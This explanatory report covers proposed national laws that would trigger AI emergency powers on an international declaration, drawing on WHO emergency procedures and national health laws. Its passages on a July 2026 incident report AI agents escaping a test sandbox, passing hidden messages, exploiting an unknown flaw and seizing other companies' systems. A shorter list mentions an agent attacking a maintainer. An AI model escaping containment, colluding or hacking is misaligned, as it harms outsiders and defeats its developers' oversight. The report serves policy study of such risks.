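# National emergency powers that activate on an international AI emergency declaration

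## What the proposal is, and what exists so far

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in a crisis, such as a war, an epidemic or a flood. Usually the government decides when the crisis has begun. Under some laws, however, the national government gains powers, or companies come under new duties, when an international organisation declares an emergency. The proposal is to write laws of this kind for artificial intelligence (AI).

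Suppose that at noon an international body declares an AI emergency, because an AI system has copied itself into computer networks in a dozen countries and nobody has managed to remove it. One of those countries has a law that takes effect when such an emergency is declared. It requires every company there that develops a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) to report to the government by eight that evening, listing the models it is running, the machines they run on and any odd behaviour its staff have noticed in the past week. No minister has to sign an order and parliament does not have to meet, because parliament passed the law in advance, perhaps years earlier.

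The proposal is hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to declare an AI emergency, and no such declaration has ever been made.

### The terms

An *international AI emergency declaration* is a formal finding, by an international body with the authority to make it (the *declaring body*), that an AI-related event endangers several states and needs a joint response. A failure confined to one country does not qualify, however severe, and neither does general alarm about how fast AI is advancing, because it does not concern a specific event. A UN official calling AI an emergency in a speech is also not enough. The finding must be formal so that a company whose reporting deadline depends on it can tell whether its time to report has started to run.

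A *pre-delegated power* is one that the legislature grants in advance, for use only when a stated condition holds. The *trigger* is the event that the law names as that condition, which in the noon example is the declaration. The closest working model is in health, where the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and some national statutes refer to that declaration.

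The reporting duty in the example took effect on the declaration alone, with no further national decision, which is called *automatic activation*. Under *conditional activation*, the declaration only permits a national authority to act, and the authority must still decide whether to do so. With a conditional law, the minister in the example would spend the afternoon with advisers. The minister might then issue the order that evening, wait for more evidence, or never issue it after concluding that the event does not concern the country.

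In practice, if nobody acts, the duty takes effect under an automatic law but not under a conditional one. Somebody has to stop the first or impose the second. This default could matter a good deal because governments in a crisis are often slow, divided or badly informed. A single statute can also combine the designs, with some measures starting at once and others only when a minister acts.

### Reporting, access and compute

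Such a law could activate three kinds of measures: duties to report, restrictions on access to models, and a pause in large-scale computing. Governments have already proposed or used some of them without an international trigger. The measures differ so much in the burden they impose and in how easily a government can undo them that it makes little sense to argue for or against "emergency powers" as one package.

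A reporting duty puts a small burden on a company, which loses some hours of staff time and runs a risk that confidential details leak. If the alarm turns out to be false, the government can end the duty the next morning. It will still have some information it did not need, but very little damage remains.

A *model access restriction* is an order that limits who may use an AI model, or withdraws the model from use. It disrupts people who have nothing to do with the emergency. A bank that uses the model to screen payments, or a clinic that uses it to draft records, loses the tool in the middle of a working day. The government can lift the order quickly and the developer can switch the service back on, but this doesn't recover the lost work, and some customers will have gone elsewhere. If a developer has released a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), anyone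 with a copy can keep running it despite the order.

*Compute* is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A *compute pause* is a temporary legal stop on some uses of it, such as training runs above a set size. A pause is technically quite reversible, because a developer can save a half-finished training run and resume it later. The commercial effects are much harder to reverse, because rent and loan payments continue while the chips stand idle, and a competitor in a country without a pause gains a lead of weeks that lifting the pause doesn't undo. To check compliance, a government also has to know who is training what, and where.

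These facts suggest that a pause should require more evidence and human judgment than a request for reports. But delaying a pause can also do more harm. If an AI system is spreading through networks, a day's delay in cutting it off could allow a disaster, whereas a day's delay in collecting reports would be a nuisance. So the strongest arguments for and against automatic activation apply to the same measures.

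### Why share only the alarm

Some proposals for governing AI are far more centralised. One combines a global cap on compute with a "kill switch" that would let a single international institution halt AI development or withdraw models anywhere. States would have to hand this power to the institution, and few governments have shown any wish to do so.

Linked national laws require much less. The international body decides only whether there is an emergency. Each legislature decides beforehand what a declaration triggers in its own territory, national officials carry out the measures, and national courts hear complaints. One state might attach only a reporting duty, while another might attach all three kinds of measure. A legislature that comes to distrust the declaring body can repeal the link. This division of labour is attractive to someone who thinks states should make most AI rules themselves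 but worries that an AI accident will cross borders before diplomats can confer.

An access restriction also suits countries with no AI industry of their own, such as Barbados, where a compute pause would have little to act on. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. According to the UN News Service report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Mottley wanted this to be a condition of the sale, so that the buyer can say "that's it. No more". That would be a purely national power, but a small government might still want to base its decision on an outside finding, since it has few experts of its own to judge what a foreign company's model is doing.

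Under automatic activation, a state decides what its emergency measures are but not when they start, so it only partly keeps control of its own powers. If the declaring body decides by vote, the measures could start against that state's wishes. Conditional activation lets the national government decide when to act, but then the declaration may change very little, because a minister who is free to ignore it is in much the same position as one who learned of the emergency from the news. How much sovereignty states keep and how much faster they respond therefore depend mostly on the choice between automatic and conditional activation. If every legislature attaches different measures, the response may still be uncoordinated.

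### What exists so far

Governments produced several texts on AI risk in autumn 2026 that partly resemble this proposal. The closest to a declaring body is an idea in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement of 21 September. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed it on the first day, as did the president of the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign that day. By 6 November, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, counted 30 endorsing countries and the European Union (EU).

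Most of the Call for Control concerns testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. Finally, its signatories ask the members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

That is much less than a power to declare an emergency, since convening states only means calling a meeting. A capability threshold also concerns what a model can do, while an emergency is something that has happened. A model could cross a threshold inside a laboratory and harm nobody, and a fairly weak model could cause a disaster if misused, without crossing any threshold. Still, somebody would have to establish formally that a model had crossed a threshold, and a national law could refer to that finding, for instance by attaching a reporting duty to it. States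 would first have to agree on the thresholds. An expert workshop that The Future Society held in February 2026 listed such agreement among the requirements for enforceable limits on AI, along with the means to verify compliance and a diplomatic coalition. The organisers thought progress on all of them was within reach.

The Paris declaration of 9 November, which President Emmanuel Macron of France convened governments and companies to agree, is more about how warnings would be shared. In the version on the Government of the Netherlands' page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call rapid alert systems essential for preventing cascading risks and forming collective responses. They see value in classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones, including loss of control over an AI system and early signs of serious harm.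 This is useful groundwork because a declaring body would need incident reports to base a finding on, and without common categories two governments could describe the same event as a glitch and a crisis. The Future Society made a related argument in October that, to keep moderate incidents from growing into crises, governments need to be able to detect and respond to them at home and to have dedicated channels for warning one another. However, the Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be.

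Developers separately committed in Paris to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This matters for any future access restriction or compute pause, because an order to withdraw a model does little if the company can't comply quickly. But the declaration contains no rule about who may order a shutdown or on what grounds, so for now the company decides. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

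Published counts of the signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies on the first day, including Sakana AI along with the nine above, and noted that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. Two weeks later, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

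The countries and companies that did not sign matter more than the exact number that did. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacks teeth. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so an alert system without them would often have to learn of an emergency from the outside.

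UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest request at the close of the Bridgetown summit, when he urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The formal call from Bridgetown more cautiously invited states to "begin discussions". Guterres wanted the framework to cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and help for countries that lack the means to take part. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The list did not include a procedure for declaring an emergency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press the request.

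The UN has two bodies devoted to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and presented a preliminary report in July 2026, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers, held its first session in Geneva the same week, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Neither role includes making findings with legal consequences. The Panel could plausibly advise a body that declares AI emergencies one day, but it would need a different mandate and a much faster way of working than periodic reports.

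Even modest UN steps on AI have divided governments. In a vote that became public on 25 November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia sponsored the draft, which supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. EconoTimes attributes the split to disagreement over the UN's role. The EU endorsed the Call for Control, so it can hardly object to international institutions for AI as such. A power to declare an emergency is a much bigger request than this draft, which would do little more than affirm that the UN is a place for countries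 to discuss non-military uses of AI. Even so, fewer than half of the states in the count voted for the draft.

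## How an international emergency is declared

The WHO declares health emergencies under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 197 states.

### The WHO procedure

The procedure normally starts in the country where a disease appears. Its government assesses the event using the decision instrument, a short questionnaire in Annex 2 of the IHR. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, require notification after a single case. For most other events, officials answer four questions: Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of it spreading abroad? Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

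Governments have a reason not to report outbreaks, because the news can reduce tourism and exports. The WHO can therefore act on reports from other sources. It must ask the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the event, the WHO can share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough.

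The WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). To qualify, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the government of the affected country, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues without its consent. An Emergency Committee of outside experts then advises the Director-General, who must consider the advice but need not follow it. The affected state can put its case to the committee but cannot veto the decision.

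After declaring a public health emergency of international concern, the WHO Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. The International Health Regulations define these as non-binding advice, so a declaration requires governments to do very little unless their own laws attach consequences to it.

*To tier or not to tier* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) describes a long dispute over whether the WHO Director-General's decision to declare an emergency is technical or political. Under the International Health Regulations it is partly both, since the Director-General must weigh both the scientific evidence and the risk of disrupting international traffic. An AI emergency would raise the same problem, probably more sharply, because the event would often involve a specific company with a specific home government.

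### The weakness of a yes-or-no alarm

The WHO used this procedure for COVID-19 in January 2020. A fact sheet on its website by VERTIC, a London non-profit, gives the dates. China reported a pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and Thailand, Japan and South Korea reported cases between 13 and 20 January. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. Its members disagreed, and the committee concluded that it was too early to declare a PHEIC, given its "restrictive and binary nature". It also recognised that the situation was urgent and should be reviewed within ten days. When it met again on 30 January, 18 states had reported cases. The committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC.

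On 23 January the experts thought the situation was urgent but not yet an emergency, and they had no formal alert to convey that to governments. A national law tied to a PHEIC would not have activated for another week. Tying more laws to the declaration could make such delays worse, because a committee that knows a "yes" will start restrictions in dozens of countries has more reason to wait for better evidence.

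In 2015, a panel that reviewed the WHO's response to Ebola recommended an intermediate alert. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments to the IHR, some states proposed a traffic-light system, and a later draft contained an "early action alert" for events below the PHEIC threshold, but the final text included neither. Zhang and Guo think this was the right outcome, citing a 2021 review committee's finding that a formal intermediate alert would do little about the real problem, the failure of governments to act on warnings. The WHO already sends governments graduated information about outbreaks without a formal alert. Even a full PHEIC for mpox did not bring fair access to vaccines, so a weaker alert would be unlikely to do better.

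The amendments instead added a higher tier, the *pandemic emergency*. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, and require rapid, coordinated international action across whole governments and societies. The Director-General declares it through the same procedure. The tier took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, though eleven, including the United States, initially rejected the amendments. There is some evidence that countries respond more strongly to a stronger term. According to the 2021 review, most countries substantially increased their response to COVID-19 only when the WHO called it a pandemic on 11 March 2020, although the term had no legal effect under the IHR at the time.

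The new tier would not have helped on 23 January 2020, because an event must already be a PHEIC to qualify. The case for an intermediate alert looks stronger for AI than it did for health. The main objection was that governments would ignore such an alert, but a law that automatically imposes a reporting duty at that level would apply even if the government were reluctant to act. A divided committee might still choose the intermediate alert when it should declare a full emergency. Governments may also come to resent having national measures tied to international declarations. Zhang and Guo recount that, after the 2009 influenza pandemic, a backlash against the WHO led to reforms that stopped tying national measures to its global influenza phases.

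### Criteria for AI incidents

AI has no official counterpart to Annex 2. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a set of eight criteria based on rules from health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields. Assessors go through the criteria in order and reach one of three results. *Escalate* means the incident requires international coordination, *alert* means other countries should receive information or support, and *discard* means no international response is necessary.

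| Criterion | Question for the assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI involvement | Was an AI system among the causes? | If not, discard; if the evidence is unclear, keep the case open and investigate |
| 2. Scope | Do the applicable rules exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model leaked, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to control the system? | Escalate on any yes |
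| 4. Pattern | Did a recent incident have the same root cause? | Assess the incidents together |
| 5. Severity | Does any one type of harm reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading across borders? | Escalate, or alert if the harm is reversible and containment needs no action abroad |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate |
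| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted incident that would have been severe reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert |

The third criterion is the most important for an emergency law because it requires no proof of harm. It resembles the IHR's list of diseases that states must always report. Gomez and colleagues justify it by the short time available to intervene, the high probability of severe and irreversible harm, and the fact that nobody sees the whole chain of events. For example, a developer may notice that its model has explained how to make a weapon but have no way of knowing whether the user is building one. The wording on loss of control also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the incident escalates unless the developer can confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down its system.

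Under the fourth criterion, assessors group related incidents so that harms that look minor individually are considered together. They combine incidents involving the same model or software component if these occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for incidents that share a type of use or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The longer windows allow time to notice connections between incidents at different companies. A developer can usually recognise a fault in its own system, but only a central body with data from several developers could reliably find the other patterns.

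The fifth criterion is ambiguous, and a legislature would have to settle its meaning. Under the framework's detailed flowchart, severe harm within one country is enough for escalation, but a shorter summary also requires the harm to cross borders. The stricter version fits an international AI emergency declaration better, since the event must endanger several states.

Even then, "escalate" is a much weaker finding than "emergency", closer to notifying the WHO than to declaring a PHEIC. National officials could use the criteria to decide when to call in a declaring body, which would still have to judge whether the event needed an emergency response. The test results suggest that a law that started a compute pause whenever an incident reached "escalate" would do so far too often.

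### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues walked ten incidents through the criteria, most of them real and documented. Five came out as escalate:

- a cyber-espionage campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code
- the mass production of non-consensual sexualised images with xAI's Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak
- psychological harm from chatbots, with around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts
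- AI-generated influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence
- the deliberate seeding of AI training data with Russian disinformation.

Two incidents produced an alert. In one, security researchers found an exposed database of credentials for AI agents. In the other, an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The assessors discarded three other incidents. They could not establish that AI had played a part in an alleged ricin plot in India, and they excluded a case of AI-assisted targeting under a military exclusion. They also discarded OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because AI might have helped detect the danger but did not cause it.

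The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as the espionage campaign. It worked much less well on the deepfakes and the psychological harm. When the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither reached level 4 in any category. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues still report that both escalated once the assessors had grouped the individual cases, so these two results seem to depend heavily on judgment.

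Continuous harm causes a different problem. Some chatbot users in many countries suffer psychological harm every week, so the test for cross-border spread is always met. Counting this as a trigger would create a permanent emergency, but excluding it would mean the criteria miss a serious harm. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. This requires agreed categories and a reliable baseline, neither of which exists yet.

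Assessors would also often lack the information they need to apply the criteria. Developers see most dangerous events first and have the least incentive to report them. Public databases are too slow to fill this gap. Most entries in the AI Incident Database appear weeks or months after the event, and the OECD's automated monitor takes one to four days to process news reports. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, which developers' own data would not have exposed.

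The test is fairly limited evidence that the criteria work, because the designers chose and scored the ten incidents themselves and had no independent list of right answers. The results are better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of how often they are correct.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A harder case came a few months later, in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve cybersecurity tests. The assessment below applies the eight criteria to this incident. It is original to this report, not a finding by Gomez and colleagues, and other assessors could reasonably answer some of the questions differently.

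*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles most of the relevant dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. In May, agents in a training run discovered they could leave one another messages on Artifactory, an internal server for software packages. In late June they took control of the server through a previously unknown flaw. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages, patched the flaw and reported it to the vendor.

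At this point only OpenAI knew that its agents had done this. It had closed the route it knew about, so it would probably have said that it could control its agents, and it knew of no harm outside its own systems. On 4 July the incident therefore best fits a near miss, which produces an alert. Agents that can seize a server through an unknown flaw could plausibly cause severe harm, and other developers may have similar weaknesses. A strict assessor might already have escalated, reasoning that patching a server doesn't confirm control over the agents that broke into it.

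The strict assessor would have been right. On 8 July the agents found a new way to communicate, and over the following days they attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and Hugging Face. At Hugging Face they went from a single foothold to administrator control of several computer clusters in under 13 hours.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet realise that the agents were its own, and asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected. The criteria arguably call for immediate escalation on this day, because an AI system was attacking a company and no developer had confirmed that it could stop the system. However, the question about loss of control is written for cases where assessors know who the developer is. A version for emergency use should state that control counts as unconfirmed when the developer is unidentified.

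By 19 July the case for escalation was much clearer. OpenAI had identified the new attack on Artifactory, connected it to the agents' cybersecurity tests and begun revoking credentials. Its agents had been attacking its own infrastructure for up to eleven days, so it had little basis for claiming confirmed control. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI did not realise until then that it and Hugging Face were dealing with the same incident.

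Later disclosures affect how assessors would group the breaches and rate their severity. By 29 July OpenAI had said that the agents had also breached other services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). Those breaches had the same technical cause and fell within the 30-day window, so assessors would have to combine them. About a third of Hugging Face's systems needed rebuilding (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*), damage that could count as either level 3 or level 4 harm. The scale of the event became public only on 26 August, 41 days after the first disclosure, when an independent report found that 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*).

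On this reading, the incident qualified as an alert on 4 July and warranted escalation from 16 July, or 19 July at the latest. It probably did not warrant an emergency declaration, because both companies were cutting off the agents' access by 20 July and there is little sign that containing the agents required help from a foreign government.

The case for pooling reports is stronger. A body that had received an alert about escaped agents on 4 July could have suspected a connection when it received Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, four days before the companies found it by accident. The WHO's timetable is also too slow to copy. It allows 24 hours for notification and another 48 for consulting the affected state, whereas these agents took over several clusters in under 13 hours.

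### Who could make the declaration

A single national regulator would be poorly placed to declare an international AI emergency. As Gomez and colleagues point out, it may see only part of an incident that begins in one country and does damage in another, and it may have no legal power over the company responsible. At least four international candidates are plausible: the UN Security Council, a new institution linked to the UN, the network of national AI institutes, and a coalition of willing states.

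The Security Council already exists, can meet within hours and can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the United States or China could block a finding about a company on its own territory. The IHR prevent an affected state from doing this. The Council also has no technical staff to examine a model or a server log. Its declarations would carry great legal weight but would probably be rare and late.

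A new UN-linked institution could copy the better parts of the WHO system, with an expert committee, one official who decides and no veto. *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, an opinion piece in Global Biz Outlook, argues for basing preparations in the UN to include countries without advanced AI, avoid duplication among rival coalitions and give extraordinary measures more legitimacy. It proposes a global coordinator who could convene governments and experts at short notice, but explicitly rejects a new "super-agency". It also proposes letting officials act when they only suspect that AI is involved, which makes sense given how little anyone outside the two companies could have known on 16 July. A new institution would still depend on states to make companies share information.

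The bigger obstacle is creating an AI emergency institution in time. Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international regimes rarely come from foresight and more often follow failures, as nuclear safety rules followed Chernobyl and new banking rules followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. If AI follows that pattern, the institution would arrive after the first emergency. The General Assembly committee's narrow vote in November on a much more modest AI resolution gives little reason to expect otherwise. Chatham House recommends that existing UN offices keep ready-made tools for particular kinds of crisis, because improvising from scratch would take too long and a comprehensive treaty may never come. A draft declaration procedure could be one of these tools, but governments would still need the political will to adopt it during a crisis.

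The national AI institutes have the advantage on technical information. Several governments have set them up to test advanced models, and they already cooperate through an international network. Their staff could probably judge a technical report faster than diplomats could. However, the institutes are parts of national governments, and the network has no mandate to make findings with legal consequences. If the network decided by consensus, every member would have a veto. The institute with the best access to a developer would also usually belong to the developer's home government, which may have the strongest reasons to avoid a declaration. The network's findings would have limited legitimacy as a global alarm, because China was not a founding member and most countries have no institute.

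The remaining option, a coalition, would be the quickest to set up. For instance, the 30 countries that had by early November endorsed Finland's call for control of frontier models could appoint one official to make the finding and agree that no member may veto it. The coalition would not need to represent every country, because its declarations would affect only those that had linked their laws to them. Its weakness is that, without the United States, it could not count on an early report from OpenAI. In the July case, it might have learned of the danger only from Hugging Face's public disclosure.

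In the near term, the most workable arrangement is probably a coalition that declares an emergency based on evidence from the national institutes. This would suit reporting duties, where a false alarm does little harm, and restrictions on access to foreign models within the members' own markets. It would be a poor basis for a compute pause because most of the relevant data centres are in countries outside the coalition, and the United States and China are unlikely to accept a trigger for a pause that they cannot block.

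## Health laws that refer to a WHO declaration

Few countries' laws mention the WHO's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024), a review in *The Lancet*, searched national laws for the terms PHEIC and "pandemic". Its sources were government websites, collections of legislation and COVID-19 measures, and outside experts' assessments of how well countries could handle a health emergency. Only 16% of the countries, or about eight of 48, referred to the PHEIC, while 37.5% referred to a pandemic. The abstract once gives the number of countries as 28, but the 48 in the title is almost certainly right, because 37.5% of 48 is exactly 18 and 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number.

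A law may mention the term only in a definition, or in a list of things a minister should consider, and the percentages do not separate these uses from automatic activation. The figure for "pandemic" is even weaker evidence of a link to the WHO, since a law can use the word and let the national government decide when there is one. *Pandemic influenza control in Europe* (Martin, Conseil and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 23 European states and found nine with emergency powers that counted a pandemic as an emergency. The Netherlands had emergency legislation that could apply to a pandemic, but only in exceptional circumstances and after a cabinet decision.

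Governments also act on WHO statements that have no legal link to their emergency powers. According to the essay *Pandemic* (2021), several governments cited the WHO's March 2020 description of COVID-19 as a pandemic in their national emergency declarations. Zhang and Guo point out that the WHO had based this description on its own 2017 guide to managing influenza risk, not on the IHR. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the WHO advised the heads of government of the affected countries to "declare a national emergency". Villarreal's *Public Health Emergencies and Constitutionalism Before COVID-19* (2020) notes that the advice did not specify which kind of emergency, and that it carried weight even though it was not binding.

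A law that refers to a declaration is worth having only if it does something that a persuasive public warning would not. Provisions in Germany, Switzerland, the United States and the European Union show what such references have done in practice.

### Germany

Under section 5 of Germany's Infection Protection Act, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can find that there is an "epidemic situation of national significance". According to the official text as it stood in July 2023, published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), there must be a serious danger to public health throughout Germany. This danger must arise either because the WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and a dangerous communicable disease threatens to enter the country, or because such a disease is spreading rapidly across several German states or threatens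 to do so.

A PHEIC is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the Bundestag to make the finding. A PHEIC over a disease that is unlikely to reach Germany does not meet the condition, while an outbreak of a dangerous disease in Hamburg and Bavaria allows the Bundestag to act without a WHO declaration. Even when the conditions hold, the Bundestag is not required to make the finding.

Once the Bundestag has made its declaration, the health ministry gains wide powers to issue regulations without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. Most of these powers concern the supply of medicines, vaccines, tests and protective equipment. The ministry can impose reporting duties about these products, ban their sale, control their prices, and keep open, convert or close the factories that make them. It can also order the use of a patented invention in the public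 interest. A company can challenge an individual order in court, but must obey it in the meantime.

These powers have rough counterparts in all three kinds of AI measure. The German text provides for appropriate compensation when the ministry bans sales or closes a factory, but not when it asks for reports. An AI law could reasonably provide compensation for a compute pause but not for a reporting duty.

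One measure in the act takes effect without an order from the ministry. During an epidemic situation, section 5a permits nurses, paramedics and geriatric carers to carry out some treatment that the law otherwise reserves for doctors, if they have the skills and the patient does not strictly need a doctor. The Bundestag's finding, not the WHO's declaration, activates this permission automatically.

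*Vorliegen einer epidemischen Lage von nationaler Tragweite* (2020), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), traces the 2020 history of the reference to the WHO. The health ministry's first draft, in March, included a WHO declaration as a ground for finding an epidemic emergency but let the federal government make the finding. In the explanatory notes, the ministry offered the reassurance that the WHO declares such emergencies sparingly and that a declaration would have no automatic legal consequences in Germany, because the government would always have to make a separate finding.

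In the bill that reached parliament on 24 March, the governing parties had moved the power to make the finding from the government to the Bundestag and removed the whole definition of an epidemic situation, including the WHO ground. The next day, the Bundestag held all three readings, passed the bill and made the finding, on the unspoken condition that the act would enter into force. Without a definition in the act, the research service later had to work out the term's meaning from the bill's explanatory memorandum. Parliament restored the WHO ground in an amendment that November.

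Germany made its first finding 55 days after the PHEIC, but the trigger and the powers were both created that same week, so the delay doesn't show how quickly a country responds to an existing trigger. It does show that a united parliament can pass emergency powers in a day, which weakens the case for automatic activation when an emergency develops over weeks. However, parliament didn't specify when the powers applied, an omission it would have had time to notice if it had drafted the law before the crisis. For faster events, such as the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, even one day is too long to wait for parliament.

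The 2024 amendments to the IHR raised the further problem that an international term can change meaning after a national law has adopted it. Germany's health ministry dealt with this in the notes to its draft *Gesetz zur Änderung der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften*. The new "pandemic emergency" has no legal effects of its own under the IHR, although negotiators had considered using it as a trigger in a separate pandemic agreement. It also makes no difference to section 5, which already covers every PHEIC. The government can adopt minor changes to the IHR by regulation, but the ministry concluded that the 2024 amendments affected too many articles and needed an act of parliament.

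That distinction would be useful for AI. Suppose a national law requires a compute pause whenever an international body declares an AI emergency, and that body later extends its criteria to chatbots that harm users' mental health. The law would then require a pause for events the legislature never considered, even though its text had not changed.

### Switzerland

In Switzerland, the declaration affects which level of government can act. The country's 26 cantons, or regions, normally order measures against infectious diseases. In a "special situation", the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, can order measures itself after consulting the cantons.

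Under Article 6 of Switzerland's Epidemics Act (*Epidemiengesetz*), a "special situation" exists if the usual authorities cannot prevent or control an outbreak and there is also an increased risk of infection, a particular danger to public health, or serious effects on the economy or other areas of life. It also exists if the WHO has determined that there is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and that emergency threatens public health in Switzerland.

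Once the WHO has declared a PHEIC, the Federal Council can act as soon as there is a threat, even if the cantons are still coping. Otherwise it would have to wait until they could not cope, or argue with them about whether they could. This is probably the largest legal difference made by any of the provisions discussed here, since a federal government that must wait for local failure will often act too late.

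In a special situation, the Federal Council can order measures for individuals or the whole population, require health professionals to help, and make vaccination compulsory for certain groups at risk. On 28 February 2020 it classified the COVID-19 outbreak as a special situation and banned events with more than 1,000 people. That was 29 days after the WHO declared the PHEIC, but only three days after Switzerland confirmed its first case. On 16 March it moved to the "extraordinary situation", a higher level that allows further measures under emergency law and does not depend on a WHO declaration.

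The gap in February shows that the local condition can delay action. The WHO had supplied its part of the trigger in January, but the Federal Council acted only when the disease had arrived. Such a delay is at least defensible for a virus, because some countries have weeks before their first cases. A country that uses the same AI services as its neighbours may have no such interval in an AI emergency.

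Article 6 also does not name anyone who must formally find that the conditions for a special situation hold. The situation "exists" whenever they do, so on a literal reading Switzerland could enter one without any official recognizing it. This mattered less in practice, because no restriction followed until the Federal Council ordered one.

### The United States

American quarantine rules refer to the PHEIC in their definition of "public health emergency". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, can detain travellers whom it reasonably believes to be infected with diseases that the president has listed by executive order. It can detain someone travelling between states who is infected but not yet infectious only if the disease is likely to cause a public health emergency if that person passes it on.

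The quarantine rules that the CDC issued in January 2017 define this phrase, in section 70.1 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations for travel between states and in section 71.1 for arrivals from abroad. A disease event counts as a public health emergency if any of the following is true:

- the CDC's director determines that it could spread widely, or that it is highly likely to cause death or serious illness without proper control
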